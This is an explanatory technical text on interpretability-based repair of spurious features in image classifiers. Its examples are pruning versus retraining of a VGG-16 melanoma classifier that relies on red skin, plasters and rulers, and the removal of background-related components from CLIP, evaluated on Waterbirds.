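If a search has found all the neurons through which a classifier uses a concept, removing them should stop the classifier from relying on that concept. Dreyer and colleagues tried this on a VGG-16 that separates melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. They trained it on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin photographs, and labelled its neurons with WhyLesionCLIP, a specialised encoder.

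The valid concepts, such as "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", came from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The spurious concepts included "red skin", "ruler", "hairs" and "band-aid". The classifier had neurons for several valid concepts, but it also had neurons for spurious ones. Neuron 272 responded to red skin, neuron 508 to blue plasters and neuron 403 to the scale bar of a ruler. According to CRP, the classifier used red skin and plasters as strong evidence for "other", and rulers as slightly stronger evidence for melanoma than for "other".

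*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) explains that plasters in photographs of skin lesions appear mostly beside benign ones, so a classifier can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless. This could be fatal for a patient who has a melanoma next to a plaster. An ordinary test won't reveal the problem if the test photographs have the same pattern. Those used for the VGG-16 included no melanomas with plasters or red skin.

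Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. The quicker one was pruning, in which they switched off the 40 neurons with spurious labels, out of 512 in the penultimate layer, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The other was retraining. They used the images that most activated the spurious neurons to find and remove training photographs with artefacts, and they pasted artificial artefacts onto random photographs during training. If a plaster is equally likely to appear beside a melanoma or a harmless mole, it no longer helps the classifier tell them apart.

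Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on test photographs without artefacts. For melanomas, it rose from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. The researchers then added artefacts to these photographs. They cut plasters and rulers out of other test photographs and pasted them in, and they made skin redder by mixing each pixel with a fixed colour:

new pixel = 0.7 × old pixel + 0.3 × (231, 128, 151)

The three numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue, averaged from real photographs of red skin. Adding this colour still reduced the pruned classifier's accuracy by over 20 per cent. Pruning made the classifier only slightly less sensitive to the three artefacts, whereas retraining made it much less sensitive to all of them.

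The paper attributes the drop of over 20 per cent to photographs without melanoma. This is puzzling, because the classifier treats red skin as evidence for "other", so adding red should mainly make it miss melanomas. That happened to the linear classifier that Dreyer and colleagues trained on WhyLesionCLIP's vectors, which got worse at recognising melanomas while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. The paper on the VGG-16 may have swapped the two groups, but the pruned classifier still depended on redness either way.

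### Why pruning left so much behind

In a VGG-16, everything that affects the answer passes through the penultimate layer. With 40 of its neurons switched off, any remaining effect of the red colour must pass through the other 472. Searching by label had therefore found only some of the neurons through which redness affects the answer.

The other neurons may each have contributed very little. Suppose adding red shifts the balance between "melanoma" and "other" by 6 points, of which 2 pass through the 40 pruned neurons and 4 through the other 472. Pruning then removes a third of the shift. The remaining neurons contribute less than 0.01 points each on average, and there is no reason to expect any of them to have red skin in most of its top images. They would not appear in the results of a text search or in a list of the most relevant neurons.

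Retraining doesn't require finding these neurons, because each mistake on an altered photograph changes weights throughout the network, including those of unlabelled neurons. The researchers did need to know what the artefact looks like, and the search helped because the neurons' top images showed them what to remove from the training data and what to paste in. Fraunhofer HHI suggests using the neurons that SemanticLens finds for both pruning and data cleaning. In this experiment, the neurons were much more useful for finding the bad photographs than for pruning.

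Pahde and colleagues give several reasons why a single neuron can represent an artefact poorly. Several neurons may respond to the artefact, one neuron may also respond to other things, and the classifier may mix the artefact up with valid evidence. They mention that the colours of a lesion can be hard to separate from natural differences in skin tone. This could affect pruning in the VGG-16, where "red skin" was on the spurious list but "pink growths" and "milky-red globules" were among the medical concepts. A neuron labelled "pink growths" would be kept, and a red tint might well activate it.

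The test may also exaggerate the failure. The formula tints the lesion as well as the skin around it, and it reduces every difference between pixels by 30 per cent. A dark lesion with a red value of 80 on skin with a value of 220 ends up at about 125 on 223, so its border is fainter. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from neurons that correctly respond to a lesion's colour or border, and pruning spurious neurons would not prevent that loss. Mixing the photographs with grey in the same proportion would show how much of the drop comes from lower contrast alone. Retraining may also have had an advantage, since it exposed the classifier to artificial artefacts before the test.

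However, this VGG-16 was well suited to pruning in one respect, because Dreyer and colleagues had trained it with the penalty on large activations that tends to make neurons clearer. Using the labels might have found even less in a classifier trained without that penalty.

Switching off neurons in an image generator has led to similar problems. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) identified 23 neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the style of Van Gogh and 14 for dogs. Switching off the 23 removed the style but also affected unrelated concepts. Switching off the 14 did not stop the generator from drawing dogs. The set of neurons identified for a concept can therefore be too broad or too small, and finding out requires switching the neurons off and checking the results.

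Pahde and colleagues recommend replacing the neuron with a direction learned from labelled photographs. The program ranks all the photographs by how far their activations point in this direction, and people check the ones near the top. The program then relearns the direction from the corrected labels. A neuron found by text search could supply the first few photographs for this process.

### Two attempts to remove a concept from CLIP

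CLIP can itself classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class and choosing the closest name. Two studies looked for the parts of CLIP that affect these decisions, and each led to a way to reduce CLIP's reliance on a spurious concept.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues searched the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's last layer. They defined a feature's relevance as the drop in the final score when its activation is set to zero. Running the calculation again for each of 30,000 features would be slow, so they estimated the drop:

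relevance ≈ activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes, and the program can compute it for all the features at once. The estimate is accurate when the score changes at a steady rate as the activation falls to zero.

The relevance ranking was tested on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes by switching off features in order of relevance and measuring how much of the score remained as they were switched off. Lower results are better. The result was about 17 for relevance order, more than 25 for random order, and between 19 and 22 when features were ordered by strength alone, without regard to the class. A strongly active feature is thus more likely than a random one to matter to the decision, but relevance is a better guide.

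For the linear classifier that recognises melanoma, two of the most relevant features encoded a red or pink tint. They contributed an average of only 4.9 and 2.8 per cent of the output, yet adding red to the photographs lowered accuracy on melanomas by 20.6 points. Average relevance depends on the photographs used to measure it, and most of these weren't especially red. An auditor who ignores features with a small average share could therefore miss a serious weakness.

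Dreyer and colleagues kept these features and trained a new linear classifier to rely less on redness. They estimated a direction for redness in the encoder's vectors and added random amounts of it during training, which made redness uninformative. Adding red then reduced the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points, about a quarter of the earlier loss.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, removed parts of CLIP's attention heads without retraining the model. Each head has a matrix of weights that determines what information it moves between tokens. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this matrix into simpler parts. Each part detects one direction in its input, writes another direction to its output, and has a number that gives its strength. The 64 heads in the last four layers have 64 parts each, or 4,096 in total.

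The output directions can be converted into CLIP's shared space, so Gentile and colleagues could describe each one without images, as a combination of a few phrases such as "ocean beach" and "surf culture". A language model then picked out the parts whose descriptions were about backgrounds, and the researchers set the strength of those parts to zero.

They tested the result on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which birds appear against backgrounds that don't match their natural habitat. These are the percentages of birds that CLIP classified correctly, overall and for the group on which it did worst:

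| Parts removed | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Parts described as backgrounds | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing random parts made CLIP slightly worse, so the improvement came from removing the parts found with text descriptions. CLIP was therefore using those parts. The gap between the worst group and the overall result fell from about 26 points to 12. Because a gap remained, either some of CLIP's reliance on backgrounds was not found, or something besides backgrounds makes the worst group difficult.

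Removal worked much better here than in the VGG-16, possibly because a bird is easier to separate from the lake behind it than a lesion is from the colour of the light and skin around it. It may also have helped that Gentile and colleagues removed directions instead of neurons, and that they could describe those directions in CLIP's own space, whereas the VGG-16 needed a second model to connect its neurons with words. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these reasons matters most.

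Gentile and colleagues measured the benefit of removal, but an engineer may want to know how much of a classifier's reliance on a concept depends on the neurons that a search has found. One way to measure this is to add watermarks to photographs of oxen that have none and record how much the score for "ox" rises. The engineer then repeats the test while holding the found neurons at the values they had before the watermark was added. If the score rises by 3 points in the first test and by 1 in the second, about two thirds of the effect depends on those neurons. If it rises by nearly 3 both times, those neurons respond to watermarks, but the classifier uses watermarks some other way.
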